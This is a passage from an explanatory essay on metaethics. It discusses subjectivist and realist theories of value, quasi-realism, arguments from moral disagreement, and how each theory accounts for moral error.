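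Another of Enoch's tests is to consider what disagreement feels like. Arguing about whether dark chocolate is better than milk chocolate feels like exchanging preferences, while arguing about whether people are warming the climate feels like trying to find out what is already true. Enoch says that arguing about abortion feels to him just like arguing about the climate, and predicts that his readers will agree. He thinks deliberating alone about whether an abortion would be wrong feels the same way.

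Enoch's remaining test is the closest to the argument above. Top hats are out of fashion, but they would not have been if we had all worn them and thought them stylish. Smoking, however, would still have caused cancer if we had all thought it harmless. Enoch thinks discrimination against women would clearly still have been wrong if everyone had been in favour of it.

He thinks these tests show that moral judgements are meant to be objective, so that if any are true, they are true independently of our responses. He does not claim that the tests prove realism, since there might be no such truths. Many believers would find that the doctrines of their religion pass all three tests, but this doesn't show that the doctrines are true.

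The spinach test may not show even that much. Suppose a woman is glad she turned down a job in Oslo at twenty, because she would have married someone there and her husband would now mean nothing to her. This isn't funny either, although his special importance to her presumably comes from her love for him. People who care deeply about something usually want to go on caring about it, whereas the child has no such attachment to hating spinach. The remark about slavery might therefore be unfunny only because we oppose slavery so deeply. The test about top hats and smoking is better because it is directly about wrongness. Few people would say that the husband would still have been the most important man in the woman's life if she had never met him.

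### Accepting that cruelty would have been good

Some subjectivists can reject the second premise and accept that cruelty would have been good in a world where everyone approved of it. They then need to explain why this sounds so terrible. One explanation is that we keep our own attitudes when we imagine such a world, much as the child keeps his dislike of spinach. We are appalled because we disapprove of what we are imagining, which need not mean that the people there are mistaken. Accepting that cruelty would have been good in that world also doesn't imply that we should be cruel, since our attitudes are different.

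People who find the conclusion monstrous may also be imagining the wrong case. If everyone approves of cruelty, its victims do too, so they suffer but do not object to being made to suffer. Someone who pictures victims begging for mercy is imagining a case in which not everyone approves.

This second explanation helps only if value depends on everybody's attitudes. On Street's view, a perfectly consistent torturer could have reason to ignore his victims' pleas, whatever the victims think of cruelty. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) notes that Street wrote an article arguing that this result is less counterintuitive than it seems. It objects that people would not be committed to her view if they were more certain that the torturer has no such reason than they were of any other evaluative claim.

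Subjectivists can consistently accept this result, but it fits badly with how reformers think. Enoch says that if a whole society accepted discrimination against women, its members would be missing something important, which is why we would want the society to change. If the society's approval made discrimination acceptable, the first person to object would be wrong. Subjectivists can avoid this by letting reformers judge by their own considered values, but then those who defend discrimination can do the same.

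### Judging by the attitudes we actually have

Subjectivists who use a rigidified standard, one fixed by our actual attitudes, reject the first premise instead. Since we actually disapprove of cruelty, it is bad by their standard even in a world where everyone approves of it. This verdict is right, but our disapproval may not be what makes cruelty bad.

An example that Berker adapts from Michael DePaul shows how this can happen. Suppose that people are required to do whatever maximises happiness, and that a certain act does so. If the act didn't maximise happiness, it wouldn't be required, and if it weren't required, it wouldn't maximise happiness. But the act is required because it maximises happiness, not the other way round. A theory can therefore be right about what would be good or bad in other circumstances and still be wrong about what makes it so.

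On a rigidified theory, cruelty is bad in the imagined world because of how *we* feel about it. This seems even stranger than the explanation it replaces. We might not exist in that world, and its inhabitants might never have heard of anyone like us, but our disapproval is supposed to make it bad to torture them. A critic can also restate the objection without imagining different attitudes, by saying that cruelty is bad because of what it does to its victims, not because we disapprove of it.

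The best response is that these explanations do not compete. A driver has to pay a fine because she parked on a yellow line, and the council's decision explains why parking there leads to a fine. Similarly, a subjectivist can say that cruelty is bad because it causes pain, and that our attitudes explain why pain counts against an act. This is coherent, but the comparison also shows what critics dislike about subjectivism. Most people would accept that there was nothing wrong with parking there until the council made its decision, but few would accept that there was nothing wrong with torture until we disapproved of it.

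### Quasi-realism

Simon Blackburn thinks we can agree, without becoming realists, that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone felt about it. He is an expressivist, so he has to explain why people call moral claims true, and worry that their own moral views might be mistaken, if those claims only express attitudes. Mackie thought this way of talking involved an error. Blackburn (2002), in *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*, replies, "The talk is okay, it is the philosopher who is wrong." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his quasi-realism as a programme, rather than a position, for earning the right to such talk while keeping an anti-realist metaphysics.

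Expressivists need to explain sentences in which moral words seem to express no attitude. A person who says "If lying is wrong, so is breaking promises" has not condemned lying, and replacing "lying is wrong" with "boo to lying" makes the sentence nonsense. Blackburn, in *An Ethical Dialogue*, suggests that we use such sentences to explore whether a combination of attitudes is defensible. If a politician condemns lying but is relaxed about broken promises, we can use the conditional to challenge him. Similarly, a sneer can't follow "if", but football fans can say "If Tottenham sucks then Everton is even worse" without believing that "sucks" names a mysterious property of the teams.

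Blackburn takes a similar approach to truth. If we decide that people must give a tenth of their income to charity, we think it is true that they must, and there is no further question about truth to settle. He also rejects the idea that people who disagree each have their own truth. Someone who has made up their mind will think those who disagree are wrong, and a relativist who says both sides are right is only avoiding the decision.

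On this approach, "Cruelty would still be wrong if everyone approved of it" is itself a moral claim. It expresses disapproval of cruelty even in imaginary worlds where people like it. Someone who says that cruelty is wrong only because we disapprove of it expresses a willingness to tolerate cruelty if people's feelings changed. Blackburn finds this outlook repugnant and rejects it on moral grounds. In a remark Berker quotes, he writes that "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing". A quasi-realist can therefore accept the second premise, and even agree that attitudes do not make things good.

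Subjectivists cannot simply adopt this reply, because they have a theory about what makes evaluative claims true, but they may be able to borrow something from it. Critics of reductive realism, which identifies normative properties with properties of some other kind, say that it allows two people who make conflicting judgements to both be right. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that reductive realists can answer by copying the quasi-realists' moves, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. A subjectivist who identifies goodness with being favoured under certain conditions might try the same thing, and condemn cruelty in the imaginary world as firmly as Blackburn does. But the subjectivist's theory might still imply that this condemnation was false.

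Berker thinks that Blackburn's account goes wrong at the start by treating "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" as equivalent to "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". The example about maximising happiness shows that one kind of claim can be true when the other is false. To repair the account, Berker suggests that when people say kicking dogs is wrong because it causes the dogs pain, they express a disapproval based on their belief that it causes pain. Saying that it is wrong because one disapproves of it would then express a disapproval based on the belief that one disapproves. Decent people do not disapprove on that basis, so a quasi-realist can reject the claim.

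The other half of Socrates' question remains. Quasi-realists want to say that they disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong. But on their view, believing that it is wrong is the same as disapproving of it, so they seem to be saying that they disapprove of it because they disapprove of it. Allan Gibbard and Gideon Rosen suggested to Berker that people should avoid the sentence and just mention the dog's pain. Berker answers that quasi-realists must still explain what the sentence means, whether or not anyone should say it. He seems right, but this is a smaller problem than being committed to the view that our disapproval makes cruelty wrong.

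Street objected more broadly in 2011 that quasi-realists cannot have both mind-independence and a modest metaphysics. If they mean what realists mean by "independent", they have to explain how attitudes with ordinary natural causes came to match truths that conceptually "could be anything" (a phrase quoted in *Applications in Metaethics*). If they mean something weaker, they have less to explain, but they have not justified making the realist's claim.

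This is awkward for Blackburn, who himself asks realists how they know we didn't evolve to be wrong about their moral properties "across the board". He could reply that whether our attitudes are reliable is also a moral question, and that creatures who evolved to hate cruelty have turned out well in that respect. Street dismisses similar replies from realists as "trivially question-begging". Blackburn's reply would at least be consistent with the rest of his theory, but it suggests that quasi-realists do mean something weaker by "independent" than realists do.

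### The moral objection to realism

Some critics have turned the moral objection against realism. If it is wrong to make our opposition to cruelty depend on what people feel, they ask, why is it any better to make it depend on an independent moral reality?

Erdur thinks that genocide is wrong because of the pain, suffering and loss it involves, whether or not an independent reality confirms that these things are bad. In her view, realists who trace its wrongness to such a reality make the same kind of mistake as people who trace it to our opinions. In *Both moral realism and relativism are wrong*, she argues that realism and subjectivism both defeat themselves, and that we should stand firm in our human convictions without looking for metaphysical support.

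Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, asks what it would take for people to change their moral views. Two people may be equally devoted to their partners, but if one of them would stop caring if the partner put on weight, that person is worse, even if it never happens. Hayward then compares three claims:

- A baseball fan says that if the Mets lose tonight, nothing matters.
- Ivan Karamazov, in Dostoevsky's novel, says that if God is dead, everything is permitted.
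- Derek Parfit says that if there are no irreducibly normative truths, nothing matters.

Parfit was a non-naturalist realist, meaning he thought the basic evaluative facts were independent of us and not part of the natural world. Such facts have no effects. Without them, your partner would still exist, her pain would feel the same, and your history together would be unchanged. Hayward thinks if you stopped caring about her because you had learned there were no such facts, you would betray her as deeply as if you had stopped because the Mets lost.

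Non-naturalists can reply that if there are non-natural facts, they exist necessarily, so no possible situation lacks them. Hayward answers that we can judge people by their attitudes even to impossible situations. Magical unicorns could not exist under our laws of nature, but something would be wrong with anyone prepared to torture one. Realists should also admit that they might come to believe there are no non-natural facts, and they can ask now what they ought to do if that happened.

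Blanchard (2019), in *Melis Erdur's Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, thinks that Erdur confuses two kinds of explanation. A physicist can explain why an object stays at rest by citing the law of inertia. Whether that law is written into the universe or is just a useful construct is a question for the philosophy of physics, and the answer does not compete with the physicist's explanation. Similarly, genocide is wrong because of the suffering and loss it causes, and realism is a theory about what kind of fact its wrongness is.

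Subjectivists defended rigidified standards in much the same way, by saying that pain makes cruelty bad and attitudes explain why pain counts. Realists who accept Blanchard's distinction therefore cannot object to subjectivism merely because it adds a metaphysical explanation to the moral one. But a realist can still say that pain is bad and that nothing further makes it so, whereas a subjectivist has to say that our attitudes make it bad.

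Matthew Bedke presents the problem as a dilemma. Suppose a reliable oracle tells a non-naturalist that torture does not have the non-natural property of badness. If she stops opposing torture, she acts immorally, but if she keeps believing that torture is bad, she seems irrational by her own theory's standards.

Enoch has also replied to this objection. He grants that realists are committed to the claim that if there are no non-natural properties, nothing is wrong, but he thinks this conditional is only "junk knowledge", meaning that someone can know it but cannot use it to learn anything new. Suppose Nadia knows that her brother is in Lisbon this week. She can infer that if the man at her bus stop is her brother, then her bus stop is in Lisbon. But if the man turns round and she sees that he is her brother, she should conclude that he has come home, not that she is in Lisbon, and stop believing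 the conditional. Similarly, a realist who became convinced that there were no non-natural properties should give up the theory that made wrongness depend on them, and continue to oppose torture.

This is a good reply for realists who are more certain that torture is wrong than that their metaphysics is correct, as most surely are. It is less helpful to anyone who insists, with Parfit, that nothing would really matter without such truths. The oracle might also report that non-natural badness exists but belongs to kindness, not torture. A realist could refuse to believe this, just as we would refuse to believe an oracle who said that two and two make five. Refusing wouldn't mean that arithmetic, or the badness of torture, depended on our attitudes.

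In *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?*, Golub (2021) doubts that any version of the objection will succeed. He suggests that non-naturalists may be able to answer it by taking a certain view of how to form metaphysical beliefs about morality. For instance, they might hold that we can learn which acts have moral properties only by thinking about what is right and wrong, so no oracle could report on those properties separately. In *Kowtowing to a Non-natural Realm*, Bedke replies to both Enoch and Golub, and connects the dilemma with the idea that a belief can itself wrong somebody.

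Even if realism is not immoral, it could be irrelevant to how we should live. Blackburn compares a realist who consults moral facts before feeling horror at an atrocity to someone who kisses their partner out of duty. Realists can reply that they don't need to consult moral facts first, because recognising how horrible the atrocity is already involves recognising a moral fact. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) asks "who cares whether normative realism is true?" and argues that we may not need normative knowledge at all to settle what to do.

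Hayward likewise thinks we shouldn't care whether there are non-natural facts, but acknowledges that his arguments do not show that there are none. The objection to subjectivism, by contrast, is meant to refute the theory. If cruelty would have been bad even in a world that approved of it, then any theory that implies otherwise is false.

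## What moral disagreement shows

People argue about right and wrong constantly, and philosophers have used this fact against both subjectivists and realists. Subjectivists seem unable to explain how people who disagree contradict each other, while realists seem unable to explain why so many of these disagreements are so hard to settle.

G. E. Moore made the complaint against simple subjectivism about "right" and "wrong" in *Ethics* (1912). Suppose Greta says, "It was right of Brutus to stab Caesar," and Paul answers, "No, it was wrong." If simple subjectivism is true, the meanings of "right" and "wrong" depend on who says them.

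| Sentence | Spoken by Greta | Spoken by Paul |
|---|---|---|
| "The stabbing was right" | Greta approves of the stabbing | Paul approves of the stabbing |
| "The stabbing was wrong" | Greta disapproves of the stabbing | Paul disapproves of the stabbing |

Greta has therefore told Paul that she approves of the stabbing, and Paul has replied that he disapproves of it. Moore compared this to one man saying he likes sugar and another saying he doesn't. Both statements can be true, and neither man has denied what the other said. But Moore thought people clearly do sometimes deny what others say about right and wrong, so they cannot just be reporting their feelings.

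He also argued that simple subjectivism has an absurd consequence:

1. Greta approves of the stabbing and Paul disapproves of it.
2. So Greta speaks truly when she says "It was right", and Paul speaks truly when he says "It was wrong".
3. So the stabbing was both right and wrong.
4. But a single act cannot be both right and wrong.
5. So "right" and "wrong" do not just report the speaker's feelings.

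The fourth step is about particular acts, such as Brutus's stabbing of Caesar. Killing might be right on one occasion and wrong on another, but a particular act happens only once.

The argument fails at step 3, as the American philosopher Charles Stevenson showed in an essay for *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore*, edited by Schilpp (1942). Step 2 quotes Greta and Paul, so "right" refers to her approval and "wrong" to his disapproval. Step 3 quotes nobody, so if Moore asserts it, then on the theory he is attacking he is saying that he both approves and disapproves of the stabbing. This does not follow from anything about Greta and Paul. Similarly, if Greta truly says "I am in Rome" and Paul truly says "I am in Athens", it does not follow that Moore is in both cities. Stevenson added that "I both approve and disapprove of it" sounds like a contradiction, so simple subjectivists can explain why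 "It was both right and wrong" sounds like one. Moore's argument does work against the theory that "right" means "*somebody* approves of it", since one person may approve of an act while another disapproves.

In his reply, Moore admitted that step 3 was "a sheer mistake", but he explained why it is so tempting. If somebody can truly say "Brutus stabbed Caesar", then Brutus did stab Caesar. We ordinarily reason about "right" in the same way, and infer that the stabbing was right if Greta's words are true. Nobody reasons like this about "I". A simple subjectivist has to say that the ordinary inference is invalid, and that Paul could sensibly say, "What Greta said is true, but the stabbing wasn't right." That sounds very odd, which is some evidence against the theory even though Moore's argument fails.

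### Disagreement in attitude

Stevenson answered the argument about sugar by saying that people can disagree without making incompatible statements. He said two people disagree in attitude when they have opposed attitudes to something and at least one of them is trying to change the other's. Moore gave a good example in his reply. At a party, one guest says "Let's play poker" and another says "No, let's listen to a record." They clearly disagree, although neither has said anything true or false.

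According to Stevenson, words like "right" have emotive meaning, which gives them more power to influence attitudes than a plain report such as "I approve of it". This explains why Greta and Paul keep arguing even though each knows how the other feels. It also explains why they argue about facts, since attitudes often depend on beliefs. Greta may, for example, try to win Paul over by showing that Caesar meant to make himself king.

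The definition is too narrow. A modern reader of Aristotle's defence of slavery disagrees with him but cannot be trying to change his mind. Stevenson could drop that requirement and ask only for opposed attitudes. But supporters of rival football teams have opposed attitudes about who should win and need not think the other side is mistaken, whereas Paul does think Greta is mistaken.

Moore had some inclination to accept Stevenson's proposal and some to keep his old view, and could not tell which was stronger. People who disagree about whether an act was right *seem* to be making incompatible claims, and he thought this was a reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that they are. He also pointed out that Stevenson had given no positive reason to think they are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he soon went back to his old view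 and said he could not imagine what had made him consider abandoning it.

### One standard for everybody

Subjectivists who want Greta and Paul to contradict each other can say that "right" refers to the same attitudes whoever uses it. The simplest choice is the general feeling of the speaker's society. Moore objected that members of different societies would still not contradict each other. He also observed that a man can think an act right while knowing that his society does not approve of it, so the man can't just be describing his society's feelings.

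Appealing to idealised attitudes avoids both problems. If "right" refers to what everybody would approve of if they were informed and impartial, then Greta and Paul contradict each other wherever they come from, and a dissenter can be correct when the rest of society is wrong. However, the theory depends on idealised people agreeing. If Firth's ideal observers were divided about the stabbing, Paul would be mistaken merely because of that division. Lewis could say instead that Greta and Paul belong to different groups, each with its own values, but then they would no longer be contradicting each other.

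Paul might also agree that every informed and impartial judge would approve of the stabbing, and still think it was wrong. He may be mistaken, but he doesn't seem to have misunderstood the word "wrong".

### Truth relative to a standard

Other philosophers have tried to solve the problem with a relativist semantics, a theory in which the meaning or truth of moral sentences depends on a standard they do not mention. In 1990 James Dreier proposed that moral words work somewhat like "I" and "here". When Greta says "right", she refers to a moral system that her motivations help to determine. This explains why people who call an act right usually have some motive to support it. Greta and Paul can contradict each other if they share a system and disagree about how it applies to Brutus. But if their basic outlooks differ, they are talking about different systems, so on Dreier's theory the deepest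 disagreements involve no contradiction.

In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane developed a theory that avoids this result, with "tasty" as a leading example. If the theory is applied to "right", Greta asserts exactly what Paul denies, and whether her assertion is true depends on the standard of whoever is *assessing* it. Her claim is true and Paul's is false by her standard, and the reverse holds by his. Greta and Paul really contradict each other, because no standard makes both claims true.

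MacFarlane's theory also deals well with changes of mind. If Paul comes to approve of the stabbing and says that it was right after all, simple subjectivism implies that his new statement is compatible with his earlier one, because each reports the attitude he had at the time. Stevenson accepted this, and explained the apparent contradiction by saying that Paul's new influence on others opposes his former influence. On MacFarlane's theory, Paul must take back his earlier statement, because it is false by the standard he now has.

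Some people like relativism because it seems to allow disagreements in which nobody is at fault. Crispin Wright argues that the idea of such a disagreement is incoherent. Suppose that Greta accepts a claim, Paul denies it, and neither is mistaken. If the claim were true, Paul would be mistaken, so it is not true. But then Greta is mistaken, which contradicts the supposition. A relativist can answer that being mistaken is also relative to a standard, and that Greta and Paul are each correct by their own. But then neither can regard the other as faultless. And if Greta tells Paul that he is wrong by *her* standard, he may reasonably ask why that should worry him. A realist would say that each was trying to find out something that neither standard settles.

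### Monogamy and ways of life

In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), the ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus observes that people think different things bad and good, and draws the more radical conclusion that "there is nothing by nature good or bad". This doesn't follow, since people have also disagreed about whether the earth moves, and that question has a correct answer.

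J. L. Mackie's argument from relativity (1977) is better because it compares two explanations of the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* describes its starting point as the great variety of moral views and the unusual difficulty of resolving disputes between them. One explanation is that there are objective values and some cultures are worse than others at perceiving them. The other is that moral codes reflect people's participation in "different ways of life". Mackie thought, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. If so, we can explain why cultures disagree without supposing that any of them perceives objective values.

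Mackie used this argument to support his error theory, but a subjectivist could accept all of it and add that things are good because of the attitudes a way of life produces. The argument therefore counts only against realists.

Sneddon (2009) states a related argument that compares ethics with science. Scientists from very different cultures can typically agree about which explanations are good, and realism about science seems to best explain this agreement. Ethics has no comparable record of agreement, so moral realists cannot support their view in the same way.

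Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, suspects that the case against realism seems strong partly because people conflate several arguments. Disagreement might be evidence that there are no moral facts, that nobody knows them, or that the two sides are not even talking about the same thing, and each conclusion needs its own premises. A general rule that there is no fact wherever people disagree deeply would undermine itself, because philosophers disagree deeply about that rule. Mackie needs only the claim that ways of life explain moral disagreement better than objective values do, not this general rule.

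### Realist explanations of disagreement

Many moral disputes are partly about nonmoral facts. *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*, a widely used textbook, describes reports that the Inuit killed some newborns, especially girls, and left feeble old people to die in the snow. To outsiders, the Inuit seemed to have little respect for life. But the textbook explains that food was scarce, mothers nursed each child for years, and hunting killed many of the men who supplied the food. Parents who valued their children as much as anyone does might have been unable to keep all of them alive. On this account, the Inuit and their critics shared a principle but applied it in very different conditions.

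Mackie expected this reply. He answered that if only the general principles are objective, much of what people ordinarily call right or wrong is so only because of local conditions. He also thought that people don't reach their moral judgements by applying general principles, but condemn particular acts immediately because the acts provoke a response in them. But an immediate judgement can still follow a principle. When we see at once which of two trees is nearer, our judgement fits the geometry even though we haven't worked it out.

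Realists also attribute some moral disagreements to self-interest and emotion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral realism. This explanation is convincing for slaveholders, who made money from the practice they defended. It is less convincing for disagreements in which neither side has anything to gain, such as whether it could be right to kill one innocent person to save five.

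The same article mentions a third explanation, that some people who appear to disagree are talking past each other and may both be right. Realists should use this explanation sparingly, because Moore criticized subjectivists for having to say the same thing about Greta and Paul.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, think that deep disagreement gives realists a serious problem in explaining how moral words get their reference. Two communities might both normally intend to do what they think they ought to do, even though one recognises only certain consequences of acts as reasons and the other only certain duties. Realists want to say that both communities use "ought" for the same property, so that they really disagree. But the communities apply the word by different criteria, and if moral properties have no effects, they cannot have caused both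 communities to use it as they do. Enoch sketches a special account of how such words get their reference. Björnsson and Francén Olinder reply that if realists need a special explanation of why the two communities seem to disagree, they lose much of their advantage over expressivists and relativists, whose explanations looked contrived by comparison.

### What would decide between the explanations

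We could test these explanations by looking at cases in which one of the supposed causes of disagreement is absent. If false beliefs about other facts cause moral disagreement, people who agree on those facts should mostly agree about what is right. If bias causes it, people with nothing at stake should agree. If Mackie's explanation is correct, disagreements should often remain even when people agree on the other facts and have nothing at stake, and they should follow differences in how people live.

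The order in which practices and moral beliefs change would also be evidence. Suppose a society gives up polygamy because new inheritance laws make it expensive, and people start to condemn it only a generation later. That would fit Mackie's account. If they condemned it while most of them still practised it, and gave it up for that reason, his account would need an addition to explain the change. Mackie knew that reformers turn against the practices around them, but he thought they were usually extending rules they already accepted.

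Realists sometimes say that existing disagreements prove little because few people have thought carefully enough. They usually have in mind reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* argues that this method probably would not make people agree. That seems likely, since people who start with different judgements can each reach a consistent view. The paper adds that if the method produced agreement only under ideal conditions, realists would still need to show that it gives people access to moral facts.

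Agreement would not prove realism either, because Smith and Lewis could both take it as a sign that people share the same underlying dispositions. A lack of agreement would not refute realism, since some truths may be too difficult for anyone to discover.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Disagreement* describes a stricter test, proposed by Wright. On his view, moral realism is unacceptable unless we can know in advance that every moral disagreement, apart from those due to vagueness, involves a cognitive shortcoming, such as ignorance or faulty reasoning. Realists could pass this test trivially by counting a false moral belief as a shortcoming. If they have to find some other shortcoming, they will struggle with disagreements about whether to kill one person to save five, where both sides may be equally well informed and careful. But realists can reasonably reject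 the test, since it assumes that if there are moral facts, anyone mistaken about them must also have some other cognitive shortcoming.

Mackie's argument is therefore some evidence against realism, and its strength depends on how much disagreement would remain among informed people with nothing at stake. This is hard to find out, because people who disagree about values rarely agree about all the other facts.

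### Flipping a coin over cruelty

Enoch has also tried to use disagreement to support realism, by asking how people ought to behave when they disagree. In one of his examples, which Manne and Sobel discuss at length in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would like to play tennis and the other would like to see a film. They should flip a coin or take turns, and it would be wrong for either to insist. The underlying principle, which Enoch calls Impartiality, is that when a conflict is due to mere preferences, the people involved should step back from them and look for a solution that treats everyone equally.

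Factual disagreements are different. Two people might have to defuse a bomb when one knows that cutting the red wire will make it safe and the other wrongly believes they should cut the blue one. The person who knows should not agree to settle the disagreement by flipping a coin.

Enoch thinks moral disagreements are like the disagreement about the bomb. Suppose two researchers have to choose between a method that causes animals serious suffering and a slightly more expensive one that doesn't. One objects to the suffering, and the other thinks it doesn't matter. The first researcher is entitled to insist on the more expensive method. But if moral judgements were only preferences, this would be a conflict of preferences, and she ought to accept a coin toss. Enoch concludes that moral judgements are not mere preferences. He directs the argument against expressivists and theories on which moral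 truth depends on our responses. He does not claim that it proves there are moral truths.

Manne and Sobel doubt that conflicts of preference generally call for compromise. If you own two watches and I want both of them, you don't owe me one. If you want to eat sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you don't have to mix the two. Enoch has suggested that the pressure to compromise arises when people need to coordinate, as the two friends do. But then the need to coordinate may itself explain the pressure. Manne and Sobel imagine two rescuers who can save a child only by acting together, and who disagree about which way of saving the child would be slightly better morally. The rescuers should flip a coin even though their disagreement is moral.

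Manne and Sobel suggest that what matters is how important it is for one side to get its way. They support this with pairs of cases that differ only in whether the conflict is about preferences or morality.

| Conflict of preferences | Moral conflict | Who may insist? |
|---|---|---|
| One friend wants to play tennis, the other to see a film | One friend thinks it better to help a film society, the other to help teach tennis to troubled young people | Neither friend, in either case |
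| One friend wants to torture a dog, though he knows it is wrong, and the other wants to play tennis | One person thinks that hurting dogs is wrong, and the other doesn't | The person who opposes the cruelty, in both cases |
| Jack wants shrimp in the couple's shared meals, and Jill finds shrimp disgusting | Jack wants shrimp in the couple's shared meals, and Jill thinks that eating shrimp is wrong | Jill, in both cases |

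In each pair, the answer is the same whether or not the conflict is moral. The first friend who wants to hurt the dog has no moral disagreement with anyone, yet nobody should compromise with him. Manne and Sobel acknowledge that their principle needs a notion of importance beyond what matters to a particular person, and that the crudest subjectivists may not be entitled to one.

A review of Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* offers a simpler answer. Being impartial means treating every *person* as mattering, which doesn't require giving weight to every preference. A taste for cruelty, for example, might deserve little or no weight.

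Björnsson and Francén Olinder explain the difference between tennis and cruelty in another way. They suggest that thinking an act is right means thinking it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences. A friend who insists on tennis gives his own preference extra weight because it is his. The researcher who objects to the painful method has already considered what everyone wants, including her colleague's wish to save money, and has concluded that the animals' suffering matters more. Expressivists and relativists can accept this explanation. If moral attitudes help people cooperate by settling conflicts between preferences, treating those attitudes as further preferences in the same conflict would defeat their purpose.

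Enoch could reply that the other researcher also thinks he has properly considered everyone, so if there are only attitudes, the two are in the same position. But the first researcher refuses to flip a coin because of what would happen to the animals, not because the attitude is hers. A subjectivist can say that this is a good reason, while holding that attitudes are ultimately what make suffering count. This is much harder for a simple subjectivist, who thinks "It would be wrong" only reports the speaker's disapproval. On that view, the researcher who says it has told her colleague little more than that she would rather not do it.

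## Moral error and moral progress

According to simple subjectivism, a woman who calls an act wrong is reporting that she disapproves of it. If so, she cannot be mistaken as long as she is sincere and knows how she feels. Yet most people think some of their own moral judgements have been mistaken. The philosopher Catherine Wilson, for example, takes it as given that she has sometimes been in the wrong morally. Critics call this argument against subjectivism the infallibility objection.

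The objection is slightly overstated, because people can misread their own feelings. A father may believe he has nothing against his daughter's marriage and discover at the wedding that he does. But this kind of mistake doesn't explain moral error. Someone who is ashamed of having mocked a classmate's stammer doesn't think she misread her feelings at the time. She thinks she saw nothing wrong with the mockery and should have seen that it was wrong.

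### What each theory counts as a mistake

Edwin, a Victorian schoolmaster, thinks it right to cane boys for lying. He might have gone wrong in any of these ways:

- He believes that caning makes boys honest, when it only makes them better liars.
- He would never let anyone beat an adult for the same lie, though he can't name a relevant difference.
- He thinks he approves of caning, but if he paid attention to his reactions he would notice that it repels him.
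- He has the facts right, is consistent and knows his own mind, but he gives the boys' pain almost no weight.

The table shows which of these mistakes could make his judgement false.

| Theory | False belief about effects | Inconsistency | Misreading his feelings | Caring too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | No | No | Yes | No |
| David Lewis's theory, if "we" means only Edwin | About means, not ends | Not directly | Yes | Only if vivid imagination would change him |
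| Street's constructivism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Firth's ideal observer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if his feelings misled him | Yes, if every ideal observer would disapprove |
| Smith's theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if rational agents would all care more |

Idealising subjectivists can therefore explain most of the mistakes that people admit to. But if Edwin's own corrected attitudes set the standard, he cannot be wrong once he has corrected them. Firth and Smith can say that he is still wrong, because they judge him by attitudes he may not share, though they cannot allow that the ideal judges might all be wrong.

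It seems possible that human beings, however well informed and careful, are unable to care enough about creatures very unlike themselves. Realists can allow this, but if they take the possibility seriously, they have no guarantee that reflection brings anyone closer to the truth.

### Egan's argument

Quasi-realists, the expressivists who try to justify talk of moral truth, have more to explain about moral error. If I believe that grass is green, I can worry that my belief doesn't match the grass. On their view, my disapproval of stealing isn't meant to match anything, so it is unclear what I am worrying about when I say I might be wrong.

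In 1998, Blackburn proposed an account of what it means to think that one's own moral view might be mistaken. He admired qualities in a judge such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He thought that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and that it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he never does. On his account, someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong, but that she might be mistaken, is recognising that she might change her mind if she had more of these qualities.

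Her ideal judge might in turn want to improve. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, imagines admiring a well-informed observer called Irene, who admires Jon, who admires Karen. The chain might end with someone content to stay as she is, but it might also loop or continue forever. In that case, the moral truth would be whatever the observers agree about from some point on.

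In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Egan accepts that this explains many of our worries about being wrong, but thinks it fails in one case. He calls a belief stable if the believer would not give it up after any change they would regard as an improvement. In *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), Ridge points out that this definition is ambiguous for a series of changes. He thinks each change should count if it would seem an improvement to the person at the time, because then someone with a stable belief has no rational way to abandon it.

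Suppose Silas belongs to a sect that despises outsiders and treats doubt as a vice. He would regard any softening of his contempt as a lapse, so his belief that outsiders deserve contempt is stable. Anna, a quasi-realist, thinks he is mistaken. Egan's argument is that she cannot consistently accept all three of these claims:

1. Other people's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken, as Silas's is.
2. Anna's own stable moral beliefs cannot be mistaken. For her to think that one might be is to think that some improvement might lead her to give it up, and if the belief is stable, no improvement would.
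3. There is no kind of moral error to which other people are open but from which Anna can know she is safe without examining herself.

Egan thinks that Blackburn's account commits a quasi-realist to the second claim, and that the other two are part of how people ordinarily think. Every other quasi-realist could reason in the same way, so each would have to believe that they had a special immunity.

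Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that *are* improvements with changes that Anna would *regard* as improvements. A belief is stable if it survives the changes she would welcome. But if her standards are bad enough, she might reject a change that would really improve her, as Silas does. Blackburn agrees that a belief is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but he does not agree that it is true if it would survive every change she could recognise as an improvement.

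The distinction is a good one, but Sebastian Köhler objects that Blackburn still has not said what state of mind Anna is in when she applies it to herself. She can apply it to Silas because she doesn't share his standards. In her own case, the changes she approves of are the ones she regards as improvements, so she would have to think both that these changes might overturn her belief and that they would not. Anna could perhaps say that she approves of becoming a better judge, whatever that takes. But Blackburn would then have to explain what she approves of without relying on an independent fact about who judges well.

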